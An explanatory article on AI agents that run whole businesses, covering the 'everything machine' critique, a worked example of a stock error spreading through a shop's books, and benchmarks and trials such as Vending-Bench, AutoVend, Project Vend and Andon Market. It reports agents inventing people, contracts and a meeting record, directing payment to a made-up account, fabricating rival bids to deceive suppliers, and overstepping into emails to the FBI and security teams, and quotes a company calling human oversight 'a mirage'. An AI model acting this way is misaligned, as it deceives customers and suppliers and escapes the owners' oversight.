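# The "everything machine": general-purpose AI agents that run whole businesses, and how their harms could be bounded

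## What an "everything machine" is

An "everything machine" is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) system that its makers present as able to do any task, rather than a tool built for a specific job. In a company, a single system would buy the stock, answer customers and keep the books, without a person deciding the steps. The phrase began as a criticism of how technology companies sell AI, but some of those companies do want to build such a system, and small versions have operated with real money since 2025.

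In the simplest case, an owner gives an AI system some money and tells it to run a shop at a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this for about a month in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces instructions telling Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Willison's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes a further instruction not to order far more than the machine and inventory could hold. The instructions left Claude to decide what to sell, at what price and from which wholesaler. A conventional program would need a rule for each of those decisions.

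### Where the phrase comes from

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, used the phrase in a Democracy Now! interview, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (4 June 2025). She said AI companies develop a technology "that they position as an everything machine that can do anything". Her example was ChatGPT acting as a therapist without a licence. Her larger, economic complaint was that the companies pitch their product as a replacement for workers, when they could build tools that help a doctor or a teacher do the job better.

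Two months later, Jürgen Geuter, a technology critic who publishes as tante, took up the phrase in *Karen Hao's "Everything Machines"* and credited Hao with coining it, "as far as I know". The June interview supports the credit, though someone may have used the words earlier. Geuter objects that companies now describe AI as a solution in itself rather than as a specific tool that solves a specific problem in a specific way. They can excuse any failure by saying that the user wrote a poor prompt, the data centres are too small, or the next six months will fix it, which makes their claim hard to test.

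Nielsen's *Friction and not being touched* quotes another part of Geuter's argument, that a person whose machine solves everything never has to acknowledge anyone else again. Geuter was writing about human dealings in general, but the remark fits companies fairly well. A bookkeeper who asks why a supplier has billed twice creates friction, but also helps protect the company from paying twice.

### What the supporters want

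Supporters have other names for the idea. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as a turn from a future AGI towards present-day questions of power, but generality is part of the aim in both documents.

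The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, traces the term AGI to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", rule-based programs that worked only in narrow applications. The institute also cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. As evidence against the pursuit of AGI, it cites a March 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Models have improved a good deal since then, and a system could run a shop competently without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

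Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, proposed a test for the commercial version. An AI system would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising an original product, drawing up an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale (Fortune, 2023). He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, and predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. Project Vend appeared almost exactly two years later and bears out about half of the forecast, since Claude sold products but other companies had made them.

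Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, and that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could probably pass it, given enough years. This is a good objection to the profit target but a weaker one to the list of steps, since a script that picks funds has not found a manufacturer. An examiner who wants to learn anything from the test has to look at how the money was made.

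Founders and investors also talk of a one-person billion-dollar company, in which a single founder directs AI agents instead of employing staff. That company would still have a human in charge, but Andon Labs wants businesses to run without people. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the start-up investor's site, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage".

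In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explained why they aim to automate an organisation "completely end to end", with no human link in any function from buying stock to closing the accounts. Backlund expects that agents will work at least a thousand times faster than people and that companies will then have no incentive to keep a person in the loop. Petersson added that partial automation gains little because the remaining humans become the bottleneck. Their premise about incentives seems sound for work such as answering routine email, but it is weaker where a mistake does more harm than a delay. For example, a company that requires two signatures on a large cheque deliberately accepts a delay to reduce the risk of a mistake.

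Petersson said that when full automation fails, the failure shows how far off the goal is. This answers part of Geuter's complaint, because a company that gives AI the whole job and publishes what goes wrong has at least made a claim that other people can check.

### From model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. It can write "order 20 cans of cola", but it can't place the order unless someone has connected it to a tool that does so. Tools are functions that ordinary software carries out when the model writes a request in an agreed format. They can, for example, search the web, send an email or read a bank balance.

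An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such tools. One turn of the loop in a shop goes roughly like this. The software sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request to check the inventory. The software runs the check, adds the result (say, three cans left) to the record and sends everything back to the model, which then writes a request to email a supplier. The loop may repeat thousands of times, and each time the model picks the next action based on the last result.

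The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and any checks the builder wants. Petersson and Backlund built one for Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. The main agent could look up its inventory, research suppliers online, send email and manage bank accounts. A second agent under it restocked the machine, set its prices and collected cash, which are physical jobs that a person would do in a real shop. If the model replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent it a reminder to use its tools and continue its mission.

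Andon Labs deliberately kept this scaffold light because the founders wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the skill of whoever wrote the software. The company goes further in a recruiting pitch on a jobs page hosted by Y Combinator, where it predicts that by 2027 AI models will be useful without any software around them except safety protocols, which would still be part of the scaffold.

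Two further parts, the context window and memory, matter for any business that runs for more than a few hours. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next except what the scaffold gives it again. A shop's emails, orders and receipts will eventually outgrow the window, so the scaffold has to drop or shorten the older material. Memory makes up for this with files or notes that the agent writes and can read back later. Willison lists a notes tool among those that Claude had in the office shop. If an order is in neither the window nor the notes, the agent can't take it into account in its next decision.

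### Breadth, autonomy and authority

When people call an AI system "powerful", they often conflate its breadth, autonomy and authority. Breadth is the range of tasks it can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Authority is what somebody has given it the power to do, such as spend money, sign contracts, hire people, publish material or read records.

The range of work an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its model. Petersson told an audience that AI performs better in simpler operations, Fortune (2026) reported. Vending machines go best, while a café and a shop are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. He joked that there was no API for a coffee maker, meaning no interface through which a program could operate it. Without one, a model may know how to make espresso but be unable to do it.

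Making a profit also doesn't prove that an agent has broad abilities. Backlund conceded that a fixed algorithm could run a vending machine tolerably well by checking what sells and sending automatic emails. He expects a more capable agent to do better over longer periods by negotiating lower prices, building relationships with suppliers and expanding to new machines.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and handed it to an agent called Luna. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the shop agent's voice, is a first-hand account of sorts of the agent's autonomy. It describes dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, the agent asks "the Board". The post replies to sceptics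 who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's, and an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence until someone checks it against such logs. The post does show that an agent's autonomy depends on which decisions it refers to a person.

Authority comes from outside the system. Luna has a shop because Andon Labs signed a lease. An owner can change an agent's authority without changing its breadth or autonomy. Suppose she cuts the limit on the agent's payment card from $10,000 to $100. The agent can still do the same kinds of task without asking permission, but its largest possible purchase is now a hundred times smaller. If she restores the limit but requires her approval for every order, she lowers autonomy without changing breadth. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers breadth ("most economically valuable work") and autonomy ("highly autonomous") but not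 authority, which determines how much money a business can lose through an agent's mistake.

### Four cases

A chatbot that will answer any question but has no tools has great breadth, at least in talk. It has no authority and almost no autonomy, because it waits for a person to ask and then for a person to act on the answer. Hao aimed the phrase "everything machine" at this sort of product, and it is a fair description of the marketing. But the chatbot does not run a company, because the owner who takes its advice still does all the work. The same model becomes the agent in Anthropic's office when it is given some tools, a bank login and software that runs it in a loop.

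A warehouse robot is nearly the reverse. It has considerable autonomy, since it may move shelves all night with nobody watching, and it can go anywhere in the building. But it has little breadth, because it only moves shelves and can't do other work, such as disputing a customs charge. Adding more of these robots would not add breadth.

The third case is a fixed invoice-processing workflow. The software reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and schedules the payment, always in that order. It can have more authority than any shop agent so far, since in a large company it might release millions of dollars a week. It runs unattended but has little autonomy in the sense used here, because a person decided every step in advance. It is not an everything machine, even if the reading step uses a language model that could also write poetry or plan a marketing campaign. The workflow uses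 the model only to read invoices, so breadth has to be judged by what the whole system can do rather than by what the model could do.

That last point causes trouble when three specialised agents share one underlying model. Suppose one buys stock, one answers customers and one keeps the accounts, each with its own instructions and tools. Each agent is a tool for a stated job, but together they cover the whole business, so the owner gets what an everything machine was meant to provide. The number of agents already varies in actual deployments. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines at the offices of AI and related companies, with either one agent or a set of agents making all the business decisions at each location.

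Whether the three agents amount to one everything machine depends largely on what separates them. If only its instructions limit the accounts agent to accounting, different instructions would make it a buyer, because the underlying model can do both jobs. A login that opens only the ledger is a firmer boundary, because no instruction can turn it into access to the bank. Even separate logins may not be enough if the agents treat one another's messages as orders. The customer agent could promise a refund and tell the accounts agent to pay it, and the money would leave without either agent exceeding its role. It seems reasonable to count the three as one everything machine if a customer's message can lead to a payment with no person or independent check in between, and as three narrow tools if it cannot.

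Logins do not solve one problem with agents that share a model. Accountants follow a rule called separation of duties, under which no single party may authorise, carry out and record the same transaction. The rule works because a second person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first, or to join in the same fraud. Three agents running on one model can fill the three roles, but if the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, the agent that approves the payment and the agent that records it may well make the same mistake.

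## How one agent would handle orders, customers and accounts

Suppose a small online shop buys lamps for $30 each and sells them for $50. A hotel orders 40 lamps and pays the $2,000 in advance. The shop promises delivery within 5 days on anything in stock, but it has only 12 lamps, and its supplier needs 9 days to send more. A person running the shop alone would check the stock, call the supplier and write to the hotel. An agent running the whole shop would do the same through its tools, and for most of these steps it would need the authority to spend the shop's money or make promises on its behalf.

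| Step | What the agent reads | What it does | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count | Stock record, other open orders | Checks whether 40 lamps are free | Read the stock record |
| Delivery promise | Stock, supplier and courier times | Confirms the order and gives a date | Commit the shop to a date, take payment |
| Supplier order | Price list, bank balance, recent sales | Orders the missing lamps | Spend money |
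| Late delivery | Supplier emails, courier tracking | Tells the customer the new date | Write in the shop's name |
| Complaint | The customer's messages, the refund policy | Offers a discount, a replacement or a refund | Make concessions |
| Refund | The original payment | Sends money back | Pay money out |
| Ledger entries | Orders, invoices, refunds | Records each one in the accounts | Write to the books |
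| Month-end reconciliation | Ledger, bank and supplier statements, stock count | Matches them and corrects differences | Alter the books and close the month |

### How one wrong count spreads

With a correct stock count, the order is easy to handle. The shop is 28 lamps short, so the agent can offer 12 within 5 days and the rest in about 10. The hotel can accept that or buy elsewhere.

Suppose the stock record is wrong because the agent recorded the supplier's last delivery of 30 lamps twice, once from the dispatch email and again from the delivery note. This is a plausible mistake. ICAEW's *How GenAI can save you time during the accounting cycle*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, suggests that AI could review emails for new transactions, but says a quick sense check is needed afterwards. Nobody in this shop does that check. The record shows 42 lamps,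 more than the 40 needed, so the agent promises the hotel delivery in 5 days, which is the correct decision given what it has read.

On day 2 the person who packs the orders finds 12 lamps and tells the agent. The agent ships those and pays $840 for 28 more, which will arrive on day 11, six days after the promised date. On day 6 the hotel complains and cancels the lamps it hasn't received, and the agent refunds $1,400. When the 28 lamps arrive on day 11, the shop has no buyer for them.

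If the agent had checked on day 2 why the record was wrong, the damage would have ended with one unhappy customer. Suppose instead that it dealt with the order and left the record alone. The record started at 42, lost the 12 lamps shipped and gained the 28 that arrived, so it now shows 58, but the shelf holds only 28. The books list $1,740 worth of lamps when the shop has $840 worth, and if another customer orders 40, the agent will again promise lamps the shop doesn't have.

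The usual bookkeeping check misses this error. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as equal debits and credits, so the totals should always match. They still match here because the duplicate entry added $900 to the shop's inventory and $900 to what it owes the supplier. The bank statement also agrees with the ledger if the agent hasn't yet paid for the duplicate. Counting the lamps or checking the supplier's statement would expose the error. But if the agent trusts its ledger over the supplier's statement, it may pay $900 that the shop doesn't owe.

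### What a single agent gains and loses

The main gain is that nobody has to pass information on. In a company with a separate buyer and customer-service clerk, the supplier's warning about a 9-day wait can sit in the buyer's inbox while the clerk reassures the hotel. A single agent has access to both conversations and could write to the hotel within a minute of hearing from the supplier. It can also check the bank balance before offering a refund, without asking the accounts department.

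When one agent handles orders, customers and accounts, mistakes can spread between these tasks as easily as correct information. For a time, the agent running Anthropic's office shop told customers to send payment to an account it had invented.

A shop run by a single agent loses its independent second record. If a storekeeper counts 12 lamps and the bookkeeper's ledger shows 42, they will sooner or later notice the mismatch and find the error. This is part of the reason for separation of duties. When one agent uses the same stock record for its promises to customers, its supplier orders and its accounts, all three will agree even if the record is wrong.

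The agent can still compare its work with records it doesn't write, such as a bank statement, a supplier's statement or a person's count of the shelves. These checks take some effort, but counting lamps takes a few minutes and would have saved the hotel's order.

### Customer service

The best-known tests of AI customer service are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family, which Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, began in 2024. In the retail version, an agent chats with a simulated customer, follows the shop's written policy and uses tools to look up or change orders. According to *CAST* (2026), this version has 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and cancellations, with a database of 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records.

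Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the post that launched the latest edition, says an agent succeeds if it makes the correct changes to the database, regardless of how polished the conversation is. Text agents that reason before replying score about 85 percent, according to the post. Sierra also corrected some of the older retail, airline and telecom tasks that were ambiguous or specified the wrong action, so a few of the earlier failures were probably due to errors in the test.

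Telephone service is harder but is improving quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. Many tasks fail because the agent mishears a letter in a name or email address and then can't confirm who the caller is.

A lamp shop's policy might fit on a page, but some businesses have many more rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks at an imaginary bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. The average task requires about 19 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent can discover some tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

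The best model in the original experiments, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the tasks. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7 percent, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* list from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, with 51.3 percent, double the original best score. The list may lack some of the newest models. An agent that mishandles about half of a bank's difficult requests is not yet ready to work unsupervised.

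These scores depend on how each customer's case ends, so they can miss a bad process. *CXBench* (2026) repeats an example from the original τ-bench in which an agent processes a return correctly but without the customer's explicit confirmation. *CXBench* scores the procedure separately from the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also checks for violations along the way, such as skipping a security question or making an unauthorised exception after an emotional appeal. In the lamp shop, $1,400 is the correct refund, but sending it would still be a failure if the agent hadn't checked that the request came from the hotel.

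### Bookkeeping

AccountingBench, from the New York company Penrose, is closest to what a shop's agent would have to do. Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, asked them to close the books, and compared their results with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's balances after the first month but did worse as the year went on. Each month starts with the previous month's closing balances, so an error such as the 30 extra lamps stays in the books until somebody removes it.

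Penrose ran that test in 2025, on models that newer ones have replaced. DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, has since run a test with a different design. Its chief financial officer, Woosung Chun, reported on CFO.com in 2026 that the company had tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 79.2 percent, and the much older GPT-4 scored 39.8 percent. In a later round, described in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), Grok came first, but no model scored above 85 percent.

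The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. ERP News reports that models were over 90 percent accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries, the individual records in a ledger, but much less accurate at complex work such as the month-end close. So an agent would probably record the hotel's refund correctly but have more trouble working out at month-end why the supplier's statement doesn't match the ledger.

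DualEntry's test has weaknesses. Chun contrasts its "real accounting workflows" with multiple-choice trivia, but DualEntry's published list of categories includes 13 multiple-choice questions on accounting knowledge. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, DualEntry's co-founder says that errors can cascade through a company's reports without system-level controls. DualEntry has an interest in this conclusion because it sells accounting systems, but the lamp shop example suggests that he is right.

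A more serious limit is that separate tasks don't show how an agent performs when it has to work from its own earlier entries. *FINCH* (2025) describes accounting work in real companies as running over long periods and mixing several tasks across spreadsheets and PDFs. For an owner who wants to hand over the books for a year, AccountingBench is the more relevant test, even though its results are out of date.

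### Inventory

The most useful recent test of how an agent handles stock and deliveries is *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation that puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Supplier orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and somebody then has to carry the goods to the machines, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. The researchers modelled demand on six months of sales records from a commercial operator, but the agent can't see it and has to infer it from sales.

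The researchers compared five models with a conventional program that applies fixed rules, such as setting stock targets from the previous 30 days of sales. All five models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the program. It finished with net assets of about 309,000 yuan, against 211,000 for the program and between 92,000 and 148,000 for the other four models. The researchers ran each model only three times, in one simulated world. Still, all three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the program and none of the other models' twelve runs did, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

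The weaker agents failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other agent, but a given machine was empty on about a quarter of days, often while suitable products sat in the warehouse. One DeepSeek run paid the 35 yuan fee to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since a visit the day before. Both agents had the information they needed but had trouble weighing one cost against another.

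The best model beat the conventional program, so a general agent can add something to inventory work. But by the paper's figures, the model used about $240 of computing per run, which would matter to a very small shop. An owner could also give the agent the program as a tool and let it overrule the program's suggestions when it had a reason.

### Several departments at once

An agent that runs a whole shop has to be good at all of these jobs, but models do some jobs much better than others. ServiceNow, a business-software company, built a test called EnterpriseOps-Gym with tasks from eight areas of office work. By early December 2026 the top score was 51.1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 ranked first of 28 models at customer service but 20th on the group of tasks called Teams. An owner who wanted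 the best model for each job would therefore need several agents, and would again have the handovers that a single agent was meant to remove.

AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, tests agents on tasks that span several applications and have rules the agent must not break. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 657 tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. An agent earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but it scores zero on a task if it breaks any rule.

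Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* shows that in late November the leading model, Gemini 4 Neon, completed 94 percent of the objectives but scored only 79.3 percent because it broke rules along the way. Completing every objective in a task without a violation is harder. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 41.6 percent of tasks in September, the highest of the three results that Artificial Analysis gave. A shop owner would probably care most about this measure, since a hotel that gets its refund but not its lamps still has part of its problem unsolved.

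### Small errors over a month

Suppose the lamp shop's agent takes 200 steps a day and gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. A step here is something small, like reading a stock figure or sending an email, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the scores for whole tasks. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free day is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. Over 30 days the agent takes 6,000 steps, so the shop should expect six errors a month, and the chance of an error-free month is about 0.25 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require an error rate of about one in 57,000 steps.

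This sum shows how quickly small risks add up, but it wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Because errors are not independent, the shop will do better than the sum implies on some days and worse on others.

A model tends to repeat a mistake when the same situation recurs. τ-bench measures this by repeating each task and counting how often an agent succeeds every time. In the banking test of Shi, Zytek and colleagues, the best agent succeeded on 25.5 percent of single attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, an agent that good would succeed four times in a row on only about 0.4 percent of tasks. The best result for four in a row was 13.4 percent, so agents must have succeeded fairly reliably on some tasks and failed almost every time on others. The lamp shop would therefore have more error-free days than if errors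 were independent, but an agent that records one delivery twice will probably do the same with the next one that arrives with similar paperwork.

In one run of the vending simulation, a single mistake caused 49 errors. Kimi K3 read that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and sent 49 restocking instructions. The software rejected them all because the agent hadn't checked whether there was enough of each product.

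In that case, ordinary software rejected the impossible instructions before they did any harm. Agents can also repair some mistakes themselves. Shi, Li and colleagues record that on day 163 of another run, GLM-5.3-Flash issued four instructions for four units each of a product when only three units remained. After the software rejected them, the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it issued the same four instructions and made the same repair. It had fixed the immediate problem without changing the plan that caused it, much as the lamp shop's agent dealt with the hotel but left the record unchanged.

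Simple checks that caught nine out of ten errors immediately would therefore raise the chance of an error-free month from 0.25 percent to about 55 percent, with no improvement in the model. But such checks tend to miss errors like the duplicate delivery. Software can refuse to ship more lamps than the record shows, but it can't detect that 42 should be 12 without a figure from outside the record. The owner has to arrange for that figure, for instance by paying someone to count the shelf each week and preventing the agent from changing the result.

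## Trials in which agents ran shops and cafés

Since early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic have given agents whole businesses to run, at first in simulation and then with real goods and customers. Andon Labs took part in nearly all of these trials. It wants other companies to use its platform for running businesses, so it has a reason to present the results favorably, but it has also published many of its agents' failures.

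### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots, and charged it $2 a day. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies to the agent's emails, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy, but doing them all for a long time is hard. A run could last 2,000 messages, which in one case covered 222 simulated days. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the agent could read only the latest 30,000 at a time, plus any notes it looked up. The score was the agent's net worth, calculated as its cash plus the cost of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person new to the task played for five hours.

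| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end, day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. Its net worth also somewhat overstates how well it did. Among the ten runs of the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the $500 it started with, and in the most successful run the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storage.

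Most of the failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning. They came later in the day, so the instruction to restock produced an error. A person would have waited or checked again. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

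Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one.

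Only nine models were tested, but the result makes a full context window an unlikely explanation for the failures. It doesn't rule out other memory failures. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never looked any of them up.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' second version, from late 2025, simulates a full year and is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500, but its score is based only on its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

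Scores have risen, though not with every new model. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk at a conference of AI engineers, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, had done worse than Opus 4.7. Petersson said Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, a high score partly reflects specific training for commerce, and owners can't assume that a generally better model will run a shop better.

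In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took the lead with a mean balance of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this record to a competition between agents, but TechFeed gives separate results for the competitive version, called Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol won in Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 also invented rival bids to push its suppliers' prices down, so its balance doesn't measure honest commercial skill alone.

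Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year. Opus 5 made about 18 percent of that. The best model in the first Vending-Bench beat the human comparison, but that was a much lower standard because it came from a beginner's single attempt.

### AutoVend

Agents in the first Vending-Bench often stopped working altogether. This didn't happen in AutoVend, the October 2026 simulation with 20 machines, where all 15 runs made money.

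Shi and colleagues found that net assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. The weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed, so the comparison can't show that the agents were managing worse. But some of them clearly failed to adjust. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. One of these products hadn't sold at all in that period and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it, but the agent ordered 80 more.

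Results also varied from run to run. The standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 46 percent of their mean, compared with about 11 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1 percent for the conventional program. An owner gets only one run, so she would care about this variation nearly as much as about the average.

AutoVend is more closely tied to real commerce than either version of Vending-Bench because its demand comes from sales records. Shi and colleagues compared it with later sales from 67 real machines and found that its total sales were within 0.7 percent of the real total. But they didn't validate how its customers respond to price changes, so an agent that learned to price well in AutoVend might not price well in a real shop.

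### Project Vend

Anthropic's office trial in spring 2025 was the first of the real shops, although part of it was simulated. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs restocked it and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, dealt with real customers through the office's messaging system.

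The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other employees then ordered metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

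Claudius found specialist suppliers quickly and turned down requests for harmful substances. Anthropic thought better instructions and business tools would fix many of the failures. It also suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to grant requests.

That explanation doesn't cover what happened from 31 March to 1 April 2025. Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote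 a record of an invented meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. It points out that the set-up had misled the agent in some respects, for example by describing a messaging service as email. For a business, the bigger worry is that the agent gave customers and a supplier false information and recovered by making something else up.

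The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius gained a customer-management system, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it placed an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and by the end loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

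Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

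Procedures helped more. Anthropic's instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, a problem to expect when duties are split between agents that share a model. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, did better, in part because it had a separate job.

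These comparisons have no control group. Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same months, and its employees grew tired of haggling. The improvement was real, but nobody can say how much of it came from the newer models.

The improved shop was still not safe to leave alone. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters found ways to get goods for free.

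Andon Labs was running similar machines elsewhere. In its August 2025 safety report, it summarized their results as more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, without giving a profit figure.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a debit card and told it to make a profit. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on The New York Times, reports that the rent was $7,500 a month and that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

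Luna handled much of the preparation. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance, and wrote a staff handbook.

The shop sells candles, books, games, snacks and branded clothing. At first it had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an SFGate reporter recounts trying to buy an Olipop soda and being told by Luna that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The clerk at the counter wasn't allowed to make the sale.

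The spring reports put the loss at about $13,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. SFGate reported that by mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

The true loss is probably more than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and two full-time clerks would cost roughly $40,000 over the same period, for a total of nearly twice the reported fall. Unless the shop sold far more than its visitors noticed, Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from another account.

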